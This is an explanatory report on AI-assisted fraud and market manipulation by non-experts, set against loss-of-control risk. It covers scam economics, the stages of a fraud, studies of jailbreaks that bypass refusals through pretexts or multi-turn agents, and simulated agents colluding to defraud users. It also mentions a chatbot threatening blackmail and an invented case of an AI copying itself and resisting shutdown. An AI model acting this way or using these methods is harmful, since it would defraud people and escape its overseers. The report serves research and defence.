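# Fraud and market manipulation by non-experts using AI, and how the risk compares with loss of control

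## What do misuse, non-expert and loss of control mean?

AI systems can write fluent text, copy voices and produce convincing pictures. A fraudster can use them to invent a romantic partner, forge an identity document or impersonate a chief executive, and a dishonest trader can use them to spread false news about a share. These crimes are older than AI. The newer worry is that AI may supply the skills that most people lacked, so that someone who cannot write code or speak the victim's language can still commit them.

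The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), by the Californian television station KTVU. The bureau thinks the count may be too low, the Australian technology site iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

Much AI safety work, however, gives priority to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. That has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the use of AI in scams as well documented and loss of control as hypothesised, though it notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Frontier AI Safety and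 Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) similarly says that misuse and crime have already done real damage, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Researchers still prepare for such a catastrophe, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a separate heading for assessing the risk of losing control.

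Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a harm that nobody has yet suffered can outrank a common one if it would be severe enough. Whether loss of control outranks fraud and market manipulation by non-experts depends on exactly which harms each category includes.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a scammer might clone the voice of a woman's son, then ring her and beg for money. The software does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent. Bengio and colleagues, who call this malicious use, cite cases in which ordinary people paid impostors posing as loved ones and executives authorised transfers of millions.

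Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead of collecting it. In a more serious case, an early version of a leading chatbot occasionally produced threats. Without being asked to, it wrote a message threatening one user with blackmail and exposure.

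There is no real case of loss of control to cite, so this example is invented. A company gives an AI system wide access to its computers. The system copies itself to machines elsewhere, hides the copies and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down, and nobody finds a way to stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that for something like this to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the access and the opportunity. They judged that systems lacked the capabilities, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, and AI can change a lot in a year.

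Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but the two are different. The user whom the chatbot threatened, for example, could still close the window. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a person might order a system to escape oversight, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. If a user asks an AI system only for profit and the system makes it by cheating, the case doesn't fit neatly into either misuse or misalignment, and researchers dispute whether the two can be clearly distinguished in such cases.

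How easily AI can be misused depends partly on the product. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for a forged passport. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure that stops or detects harmful use. Banning a scammer's account is another. Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. Users can retrain these models to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the models or see how people use them.

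An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or placing trades, with little human involvement. It can send a scam message, read the reply and write back, whereas a chatbot drafts the message for a person to send.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by comparing people who attempt a task with an AI system and people who attempt it with a baseline, such as the internet without AI. Suppose ten in a hundred beginners with a search engine can write a message that fools its reader, and thirty in a hundred can do so with AI. The uplift is twenty percentage points rather than thirty, because ten of the thirty could have succeeded with a search engine. A model that explains how a well-known scam works provides no uplift if the first page of search results explains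 it just as well.

A fraudster without AI could use a search engine, but he could also hire a translator, designer or programmer to supply the skills he lacks. If he wants to deceive Germans and speaks no German, an AI system that writes perfect German is far more useful to him than a search engine, while compared with a translator it saves him a fee, some waiting and the risk that the translator goes to the police. Those savings may still matter a lot, but they don't show that AI made the crime possible. A search engine is the fairer baseline for someone with no money and no contacts, and hired help is fairer for someone who has them.

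Baselines are also hard to measure. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, graded models' answers to criminal requests on two six-point scales. One measured whether an answer was ready to use in a crime, and the other whether it gave more information than a person could find online. On the second scale, level two meant the equivalent of basic search results, and level three meant information organised more efficiently than manual research would manage. Most answers scored two or lower on both scales. However, experts estimated what a search would turn up, and the researchers did not have anyone carry out the searches, which they list as a limitation.

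They also cite earlier work arguing that capability tests can give a wrong estimate of risk because they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale. Even if a fraudster learns nothing new from a model, the model may still produce in an hour text that would take the fraudster a week to type.

### Three kinds of user

Mai and colleagues wrote each of their test scenarios for three kinds of criminal: a lone individual with limited technical skill, a lone individual who knows programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group that may have members in specialised roles.

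Here, "non-expert" means a person who lacks the technical or criminal skill that the harmful act would need without AI. The lone individual with limited skill comes closest to this definition. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task as well as the person. A good programmer who has never deceived anyone face to face and does not know how to move stolen money is a non-expert at most of what a fraud involves. An experienced confidence trickster who cannot code is an expert at the hardest part of some frauds but a beginner at others.

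Evidence about one kind of user is easy to misapply to another. Suppose the police find that a gang used faked video to steal several million dollars. That is good evidence that AI is useful to a gang which already had staff, scripts and a way to launder the proceeds, but poor evidence about what a beginner could do alone with the same software. Likewise, a test in which chatbots teach beginners very little does not show that gangs gain little, because a gang may already know how to run the scam and want AI only as cheap labour.

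Non-experts also far outnumber skilled criminals, so a small uplift could lead to a lot of crime if it enabled even a small share of those who want to steal to do so. It could also lead to almost none if everyone it helped still lacked the same necessary skill. The effect depends on what a fraud requires from start to finish.

### The six stages of a fraud

Mai and colleagues divide a fraud into six stages, which they drew from British fraud law and past incidents and then checked with law enforcement and policy experts. An invented case shows how the stages fit together. Colin, who is out of work and has never written code, decides to try a romance-baiting scam, in which the scammer builds a false relationship with someone and then asks for money, often as an investment.

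Colin starts with *planning*, where he decides what sort of person to approach, what story to tell and what to ask for in the end. In the *reconnaissance* stage, he finds Ruth, a retired teacher, on a dating app and learns from her public posts that she is widowed and likes sailing. In the *falsification* stage, he invents Mark, a marine engineer working abroad, and gives him photographs and a past.

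*Engagement* takes the longest. As Mark, Colin writes to Ruth every day for two months, remembers her sister's operation, and eventually mentions an investment that has done well for him. Ruth sends £4,000. Meanwhile, another user complains about Mark, and the app closes his profile. Colin works out what gave him away, changes it and returns, which is *evasion*. Because his story worked, he then tries it on forty people across several sites, which is *scaling*. A man working alone soon runs out of time for this.

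AI could plausibly help Colin at every stage, but the fraud fails if any one stage fails. Even excellent love letters won't help him if the app deletes each profile within a day. An experiment that tests only one stage, such as whether a model can write a persuasive message, is therefore weaker evidence about completed frauds than it may seem.

The six stages also omit cashing out, which means moving stolen money to where the thief can spend it without getting caught. Ruth's £4,000 has to go into an account, and Colin needs to empty it before her bank or the police freeze it. A chatbot can advise him on this but cannot supply a bank account in another person's name.

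### Fraud and market manipulation in law

Under section 2 of Britain's *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain, or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. Colin therefore committed fraud as soon as he sent the first lie with that aim, long before Ruth paid and whether or not anyone believed him. The lie doesn't have to reach a human being, because the section also covers representations submitted to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, such as a forged document uploaded to a bank's automatic identity check. Mai and colleagues note that other sections of the Act deal with possessing, making or supplying articles for use in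 fraud.

None of this depends on the method used. A person who knowingly tells a lie commits the same offence whether they wrote it by hand or had a language model write it.

Market manipulation means distorting the price of a traded asset so that it no longer reflects real supply, demand or value. The broad definition in Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2024 version) includes fixing a price at an artificial level, as well as trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Article 15 bans both manipulation and attempted manipulation. Three forms of manipulation are most relevant to AI.

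The simplest form of market manipulation is spreading false news. For example, someone bets that a company's share price will fall, then publishes an invented report that its factory has burned down. The European definition covers spreading false or misleading information by any means, including the internet and rumours, if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false. "Ought to have known" is a lower standard than intent, and it may cover people who pass on AI-written stories without checking them.

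In a pump and dump, the manipulator promotes an asset they already own with false claims, then sells it at the raised price. When the promotion stops, the price drops and the buyers lose money. The SEC, the American markets regulator, warns that very small listed companies are especially vulnerable because the public often has little information to check claims against. American law has treated the scheme as securities fraud since at least 1934, according to *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025). European law goes further in that even a sincere opinion counts as manipulation if a person with access to the media voices it about an asset without disclosing that they already hold it, then profits from the effect on its price.

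Spoofing deceives other traders without words. The trader places orders to buy or sell, intending to cancel them before anyone can accept, so that others see supply or demand that does not exist. Congress made this a crime in 2010, and a federal appeals court observed in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) that high-frequency trading, in which computers place and withdraw orders at great speed, had created an opportunity for it. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, while the European rule on misleading orders depends on their actual or likely effect. This makes the European rule easier to apply to a trading program that has come to use the tactic without anyone intending it.

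## How does AI change the cost of running a scam?

Running a scam takes a lot of time, and most people a scammer contacts never pay. If Ruth had grown suspicious when Colin first mentioned the investment, his two months of messages would have earned him nothing.

### Why scammers tell implausible stories

In the best-known email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. Scammers still use this story even though it is notorious enough to have become a joke. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) found that 51% of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named another West African country. Since scammers make up the rest of the story, they could just as easily claim to be writing from a country not associated with the scam, such as Portugal.

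Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that scammers have a good reason to tell absurd stories instead of believable ones. The first email costs almost nothing to send. The expense starts when somebody replies, because the scammer then has to write back, answer questions and sometimes telephone. The worst outcome for the scammer is when someone corresponds for weeks and then backs out when asked for money. An absurd story puts off almost everyone who would eventually back out, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley expects that a more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

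He worked this out from a model rather than from scammers' accounts, but people who have done the work describe something similar. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Traffickers had forced many of them into the job. Workers ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and they drop anyone who is poor, slow to reply or persistently doubtful. A lonely stranger on a dating app is a believable story, so the wording doesn't filter out poor targets. Workers have to do that themselves, and they would have little reason to if conversation took no effort.

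### A worked example

Herley's model comes down to one line:

profit = N[d·t·G − (1−d)·f·C]

A scammer contacts N people and could defraud a share d of them. A share t of these potential victims pay, and each payer brings in G after the cost of persuading them. Among the people he couldn't defraud, a share f reply, and each of those conversations costs him C.

Suppose Colin contacts 100,000 people, 100 of whom he could defraud. Half of those pay him $2,000 each, for a total of $100,000. If he tells an absurd story, only 1% of the others reply, and each fruitless conversation costs him $20 of his time. He loses about $20,000 this way and keeps about $80,000. If he tells a plausible story instead, 6% of the others reply. Those nearly 6,000 fruitless conversations cost him about $120,000, so he loses about $20,000 overall.

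Now suppose an AI system holds the conversations for 20 cents each. The same 6,000 cost about $1,200, and Colin makes about $99,000.

At this point the plausible story has merely stopped being ruinous. The absurd one would still earn slightly more, because it wastes even less. The plausible story earns more only if it also wins over more of the 100 people whom Colin could defraud, as Herley expects it would. If 80 of them pay instead of 50, the profits look like this:

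| Cost of a fruitless conversation | Absurd story: 50 pay, 1% of the others reply | Plausible story: 80 pay, 6% of the others reply |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| $0.20 | $99,800 | $158,800 |

With these numbers, the plausible story becomes the better choice once a fruitless conversation costs less than about $12. If the cost falls far enough, Colin doesn't need a filter at all. Herley shows that pursuing everyone is profitable when d is greater than C/(G + C). Colin must be able to defraud about one person in 100 if a conversation costs $20, but only one in 10,000 if it costs 20 cents.

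Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models a few months after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that the labour of persuading those who reply limits scams run by people, and that a single scammer with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. They also expected the pool of victims to grow, since far more people will fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for an email about a king's lost billions. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar says that many people have felt safe because they are too clever to fall for the Nigerian email, and that this will protect them less as sophisticated cons get cheaper.

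### Estimates of the real cost

The 20-cent figure is invented, but researchers have estimated some of the real costs. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, studied personalised emails designed to get the reader to click a harmful link. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took them about 34 minutes. Their AI tool did both for about four cents, and people clicked about as often. The writing alone costs $0.002 to $0.004 an email, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026).

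Heiding, Lermen and their colleagues then compared a phisher's hourly profit with average wages in the United States and worldwide. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. On those assumptions, an expert who writes the emails by hand makes $31 an hour less than the average American worker and about $1 more than the average worker worldwide. A phisher who fully automates the emails makes $66 an hour more than the average American worker and $98 more than the average worker worldwide. But if only 0.6% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, even a phisher who automates makes less than the average American worker.

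These profit estimates are probably too high. The researchers took their payment rates from legitimate marketing because they could find no credible figure for fraud, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. That time makes up much of C in Herley's model. Their calculations are good evidence that the first message has become cheap, but much weaker evidence about the cost of the later steps.

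Telephone scams are a better test because the call includes the conversation. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, concluded that present AI callers are dangerous mainly because they are cheap, not because they are unusually persuasive. According to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, human callers at American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice models would make between $1 and $3. The human figure assumes five-minute calls, $450 from each victim, and payment from only 0.6% of the people the caller persuades, according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026).

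Comparing the cost of AI with American wages favors AI. Heiding wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects that to change. Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed also said that trafficked workers cost less than AI access. AI saves the most for someone whose own time is valuable and who has nobody else to do the work.

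### What AI does not make cheap

Herley's equation leaves out the cost of reaching people. This omission hardly matters for email. Spam filters block senders who use the same web domain too often, but buying new domains adds only about a cent per message, according to the email study. Reaching people on dating apps can cost much more. Gressel and colleagues report that scam groups often set up their profiles with bought identities, which cost $70 to $100 each. If each profile reached 100 people before the app removed it, Colin would need 1,000 profiles to reach his 100,000 people. At $85 each, the profiles would cost $85,000, which is most of his $99,000.

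The scammer faces identity checks again when he needs a bank account, and AI helps him pass some of them. SmarterArticles describes a tool that Nigerian fraud rings use to forge photographs of a person holding an identity document, so that they can pass banks' remote checks. The tool doesn't help if a bank requires customers to come to a branch.

Live contact with victims is getting cheaper, but unevenly. When a victim insists on a video call, the groups that Gressel and colleagues studied use face-swapping software or a human stand-in. Phone calls need less human help. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Group-IB found a kit for sale in which a language model with a synthetic voice poses as a bank employee and conducts the whole call. In romance-baiting operations, however, senior staff still take over to extract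 large sums, because a mistake then would waste weeks of work.

The cost of cashing out is the hardest to reduce. Thieves often rely on money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on for a commission, sometimes believing they have a real job. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains why a thief with a stolen bank password needs a mule. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password, which means the thief can't keep money moved that way.

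*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example in which a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 abroad in a transfer that can't be reversed. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has then gained $8,100 at the mule's expense, so the thief has really robbed the mule.

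Mules also seem to be scarce. Criminals were offering stolen passwords for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which suggests that the rest of the value lay in getting the money out. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen logins might outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Both figures are rough, and the prices come from anonymous advertisements that may never have led to a sale. Still, Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, a tool that only helped thieves steal more passwords would not increase it.

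Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to stolen American bank passwords, and it applies only partly to victims whom a scammer persuades. Ruth authorised her payment herself, so the refund rule that makes stolen passwords nearly worthless does not protect her in the same way. Many romance-baiting victims pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those payments. Colin could create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, but he would usually have to show it to an exchange to convert the contents into ordinary money. Cashing out is therefore easier after persuasion than after password theft, but it still takes accounts that the police can't trace to him, and banks can make it harder by delaying suspicious payments.

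Herley suggested wasting scammers' time by flooding them with decoys, plausible targets who will never pay. AI makes this less effective because it lowers the cost of each conversation. Talking to 6,000 decoys would have cost Colin $120,000 at the old price, but would cost him $1,200 at the new one. Decoys can also help defenders find the accounts scammers use, by asking where to send the money. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that used language models to engage scammers more than 2,600 times over five months to gather intelligence on the mule accounts and wallets they depend on.

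### Newcomers and established groups

Newcomers seem to have the most to gain, because AI can do work they could never have hired enough people to do. In one romance-baiting operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, did nothing but find targets and chat to them. Newcomers can also buy much of what else a scam requires. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200.

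Ready-made kits matter because building the AI tools is expensive. In both studies, Heiding and his colleagues estimated that the work takes 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. To earn that back, an email phisher would need to target nearly 10,000 people at the middle payment rate, and an AI caller would have to call people nonstop for 226 to 655 days. A kit spreads the cost over everyone who buys it. The voice study, as SmarterArticles quotes it, found AI calling viable "at scales accessible to individual bad actors".

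Established groups may benefit more than newcomers because they already control what is still scarce, such as mules. Colin has no mules, so he would have to pay someone who does. If that person took 95% of the proceeds, as the old password prices imply, Colin's gain from each victim would fall from $2,000 to $100, and his profit from $99,000 to about $3,800. Without AI he would have lost money with either story, so AI has brought him into the business, but nearly all the proceeds would go to someone who was already in it. The cut is probably lower when the victim pays willingly. Even so, if thousands of people like Colin started at once, they would be bidding for the same mules.

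New scammers would also be competing for the same victims. Florêncio and Herley call password theft a terrible business because almost anyone can take it up, so more thieves share the money while banks and the public grow warier. Scammers learn from past victims who is likely to pay, and a beginner has none to learn from. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker who overestimates the number of victims, the gain from each and his own ability to pick them expects nearly 7,000 times the return he gets. AI makes it cheaper to talk to targets, so such mistakes waste less money, which helps beginners more than experts.

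Established scam groups use AI. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about it, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The routine uses were polishing messages, translating them and drafting replies. SmarterArticles cites an INTERPOL finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. Some of that difference may exist because the groups that adopt AI were better run to begin with.

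There is less evidence about beginners. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on data from the cybercrime underground up to the end of 2025, concludes that AI mostly helped people who already had skills, and that AI coding tools gave less skilled people little beyond what ready-made scripts already offered. That finding is about writing code, so it may not apply to romance scams, which need hardly any.

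Established groups have probably gained more money from AI so far, while newcomers have gained more relative to what they could do before. That could change if someone sold beginners a service for cashing out stolen money as cheaply as others now sell automated calls.

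## How much does AI help a person without skill?

Cheap AI conversation helps Colin only if the AI is good at it. Researchers have studied this by grading chatbots' answers to criminal requests, trying AI-written messages on volunteers and simulated victims, and reading criminals' own forums. The results seem to conflict. Most of the chatbots' answers were useless to a criminal, but the AI-written messages often worked as well as human-written ones, and the criminals on the forums were largely unimpressed with AI.

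### Answers to criminal requests

Mai and colleagues tested how much 14 language models would help a criminal with three frauds: a romance scam, identity theft, and a scam in which someone poses as a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. For each fraud and each of their three kinds of criminal, they sent the model twelve prompts, two for each of their six stages of fraud, with the second asking for more detail. One version of the prompts stated the criminal purpose, and another asked for the same things under an innocent pretext, such as research for a talk on security. Across all settings, this came to 20,088 evaluations, and they ran each one five times.

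Another AI model graded the answers. On the six-point scale for usability, a one is a refusal, a two is generic information, a three is a draft that needs more work, and a four is something a criminal could use immediately. Fives and sixes are for tools that carry out the task themselves. Of the answers, 88.5% scored one or two and only 5.6% scored four or more. The models did somewhat better on the scale for information. About a third of the answers scored higher than the experts' estimate for a web search, but often they only explained more and produced nothing Colin could send to Ruth.

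A low score can mean that a model was unable to help or that it refused, and refusals clearly mattered. Two of the 14 models were open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored four or more for usability. Some of their safety training remained even so. When asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, one of them gave an answer that scored four but included the advice "Don't try to create a fake persona or backstory". Both models were small, so the study doesn't show how much a large one would help with its safeguards removed. Among the other 12, newer and larger models did not consistently score higher, perhaps because better safety training offset their greater ability.

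Wording also mattered, as the innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for usability and 1.2 points for information. The kind of criminal made almost no difference. In the statistical analysis, the gap between the most and least helpful models was about 14 times as wide as the gap among the beginner, the programmer and the group. Skill could still matter in fraud, because nobody in the study had to act on the answers, and a programmer can repair a faulty script that would leave Colin stuck.

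The test has other limits. It covered only text, not cloned voices or forged documents. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The test also didn't compare people attempting the same tasks with and without AI. The prompts were fixed in advance, which could bias the results in either direction. A real user can rephrase a question after a bad answer, and the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards, so a persistent criminal might get more help than the test measured. But people who knew what a fraud requires wrote and ordered the prompts, so a beginner who doesn't know what to ask might get less.

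Some chatbots complied more readily when the request was only for a scam message. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) made 240 requests for messages aimed at older people, using six leading models of that year. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four styles of request. Meta's AI wrote an email offering pensioners free coffee, although the prompt included the goal of scamming them for money. If one company's chatbot refuses, a beginner can try another's.

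### Trials on people

Even if a chatbot doesn't refuse to write a scam email, the email may fool nobody. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on 101 people from in and around universities. The 34-minute and four-cent figures in the last section come from the same trial. The volunteers expected marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks.

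One group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down to get it past the filters, and 12% clicked on the link. An email by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself. When a person could correct the AI's emails first, 56% clicked. Each group had about 25 people, so a single click changes the result by four percentage points, and the trial can't show which of the last three methods was best. The gap between them and the spam is much too wide for one or two clicks to explain.

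Experts built the AI tool and tested its instructions extensively before they sent anything, so the jump from 12% to 54% shouldn't be treated as the uplift a beginner would get from AI. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to apply for research jobs. A beginner who copied that email could have done just as well with this audience without AI. The AI tool wrote to each person about their own work, and found accurate and useful information on 88% of them, so its advantage should be larger with a more varied set of targets.

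Heiding and Lermen tested less personal emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each received one to three emails written by AI models, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

These figures show that AI-written emails can fool older people, but not that AI made the emails more effective, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. Twelve of the 268 emails succeeded, or about 4.5%. That is lower than the rate for ordinary spam in the earlier trial, but the volunteers in the two trials were so different that the comparison means little. The older volunteers had also agreed to take part in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may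 have made them more careful than usual.

Gressel and colleagues also tested a later stage of fraud, the slow middle stage of a romance-baiting scam, when the scammer wins the target's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive". As a group, the volunteers sent the AI most of their messages and reported trusting it more than the human partners.

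The human partners were university recruits, not real scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, and the researchers think experienced scammers would do better. Near-beginners are still a useful comparison for measuring uplift. If the result holds up in a larger trial, someone like Colin would get better results by handing his conversations to an AI agent than by writing them himself.

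He could not do this with an ordinary chatbot, however, because it replies instantly in flawless paragraphs and never writes first. The researchers had to build software around two language models to make them pass for a person over a whole week. Colin would have to buy something similar or find someone to build it. Getting someone to install a free app is also much easier than getting them to send £4,000. And the AI recommended a productivity tool while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which may account for some of the gap.

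None of these trials measures uplift directly, because none of them compared beginners who had AI with beginners who did not.

### Trials on simulated victims

Researchers can't let an AI steal from volunteers, so some have used software as the victim. In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) built an AI agent that plans a scam call and adapts to the replies. He tested it with three language models in five kinds of scam, including fake lottery wins and fake job offers. The models refused between 84% and 100% of the time when he requested the scam in a single prompt, but between 17% and 32% of the time when the agent spread the same scam over a conversation.

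The agent completed every step of its plan in 43% to 74% of conversations, depending on the model and the scam. The exact figures need some caution because many of them are not multiples of 5%, which is all that the 20 runs Badhe reports for each combination could produce.

More importantly, the agent could complete the plan without deceiving anyone, because the victims were simple scripts that acted compliant, sceptical or cautious. The conversations took place in text, although the agent can also speak. Five people read 50 of its transcripts and 50 from real scam calls. They rated the agent's transcripts 3.6 out of five for persuasiveness and the real ones 3.9. The trial is good evidence that refusals that stop a single request can fail against an agent, but weaker evidence about what would happen on the telephone.

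Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a whole social media platform. Ten AI agents had instructions to get money out of as many users as possible, and another hundred played ordinary users with different ages and personalities. The fraudsters could post in public, send private messages and secretly coordinate with one another. The researchers changed the model behind the fraudsters and kept the one behind the victims the same. Some of the results were:

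| Model behind the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private chats that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |

More capable models generally defrauded more users, with exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 was less successful in private than Claude 4 Sonnet but reached far more people. Its agents commented constantly, which kept their posts visible, and often worked together on the same victim. When the researchers removed the private channel between the fraudsters, the share of users DeepSeek-R1 defrauded fell from 41% to 17%.

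The models rarely refused. One large Llama model often chose to do nothing, but among the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at only 0.3%. Ren and colleagues think this is because developers train models to refuse harmful questions, and that training doesn't carry over to agents choosing their next action. The models may also have been more willing to defraud users because the users were plainly simulated.

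The person in charge only had to supply the goal, so the results would be alarming evidence of what beginners can do if real people behaved like the simulated users. But the results depended heavily on which model played the victims. DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters defrauded 11% of users when a middling model played the users, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 itself did. Nobody knows which is closer to a real person. The reported figures for DeepSeek-V3 with ten fraudsters and a hundred users also range from 11% to 18% across experiments, so small differences between models mean little.

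### What criminals discuss on their forums

Criminals have a financial incentive to adopt profitable tools, so their forums are a useful check on the experiments. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by researchers from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, draws on nearly 98,000 forum threads from the three years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. They argue that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to crime because a well-funded expert can do things that would never be profitable for an ordinary criminal.

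Forum users explained that AI coding tools mostly helped people who already had skills because you have to know what to ask for and notice when the code is wrong. Until late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots without safeguards, under names such as WormGPT. Beginners often asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that any of them went on to produce working tools. The apparent makers of one of these chatbots admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions, and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

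Refusals did hinder people. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which were slower and less capable.

AI was more useful for fraud than for hacking. Forum members used it in romance scams, and in schemes that run a very large number of web pages or fake accounts, each earning a little money. One described answering every message in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, holding a live video call with a fake face. Others warned that hardly anyone made a steady income this way. Some thought people had become warier of automated chat, or that lonely people who might once have fallen for a scammer were now talking to chatbots instead.

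Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, for 32 terms connected with AI. Of about 373,000 posts and comments, 1,102 (0.3%) contained at least one of the terms. Nearly two thirds of these were in the hacking community, while the bank fraud community had three and the money laundering community had five. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge. That seems much too strong, since even in the hacking community only about 1% of posts and comments mention it.

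The 0.3% figure probably understates AI's importance. The data begin in 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, and mentions became about 20 times as frequent after its release. People also use tools they never discuss. The trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had no reason to post on Dread about their daily use of ChatGPT. The Cambridge researchers warn that open forums reveal little about closed groups, and they suspect that deepfake fraud is happening in the more professional operations. Group-IB found a kit for automated bank calls on sale, so some sellers do offer tools of a kind the Cambridge researchers hardly saw.

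### Why the results seem to conflict

Giving a criminal information, persuading a victim and carrying out a whole fraud are different tasks, and AI can be good at one of them and nearly useless at another.

Colin mostly needs somebody to write to Ruth every day, but Mai and colleagues tested the supply of information. He could get the outline of a romance scam from a search engine. Very little of the daily writing looks criminal. A message asking about her sister's operation would score close to zero for criminal usefulness, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write it. A chatbot that scores badly as a criminal adviser can therefore still be very good at writing Colin's messages. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, and the filters caught none of them.

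AI can make a person much more persuasive but add few completed frauds if most payments are blocked. Suppose that Colin could persuade 18 people in 100 to pay him without AI and 46 with it, the percentages from the WhatsApp trial. A trial of persuasion would show a gain of 28 percentage points. But if banks and exchanges froze 19 of every 20 payments, he would complete about one fraud per 100 targets without AI and about two with it. His income would more than double, but anyone looking for a wave of new fraudsters would see almost no change.

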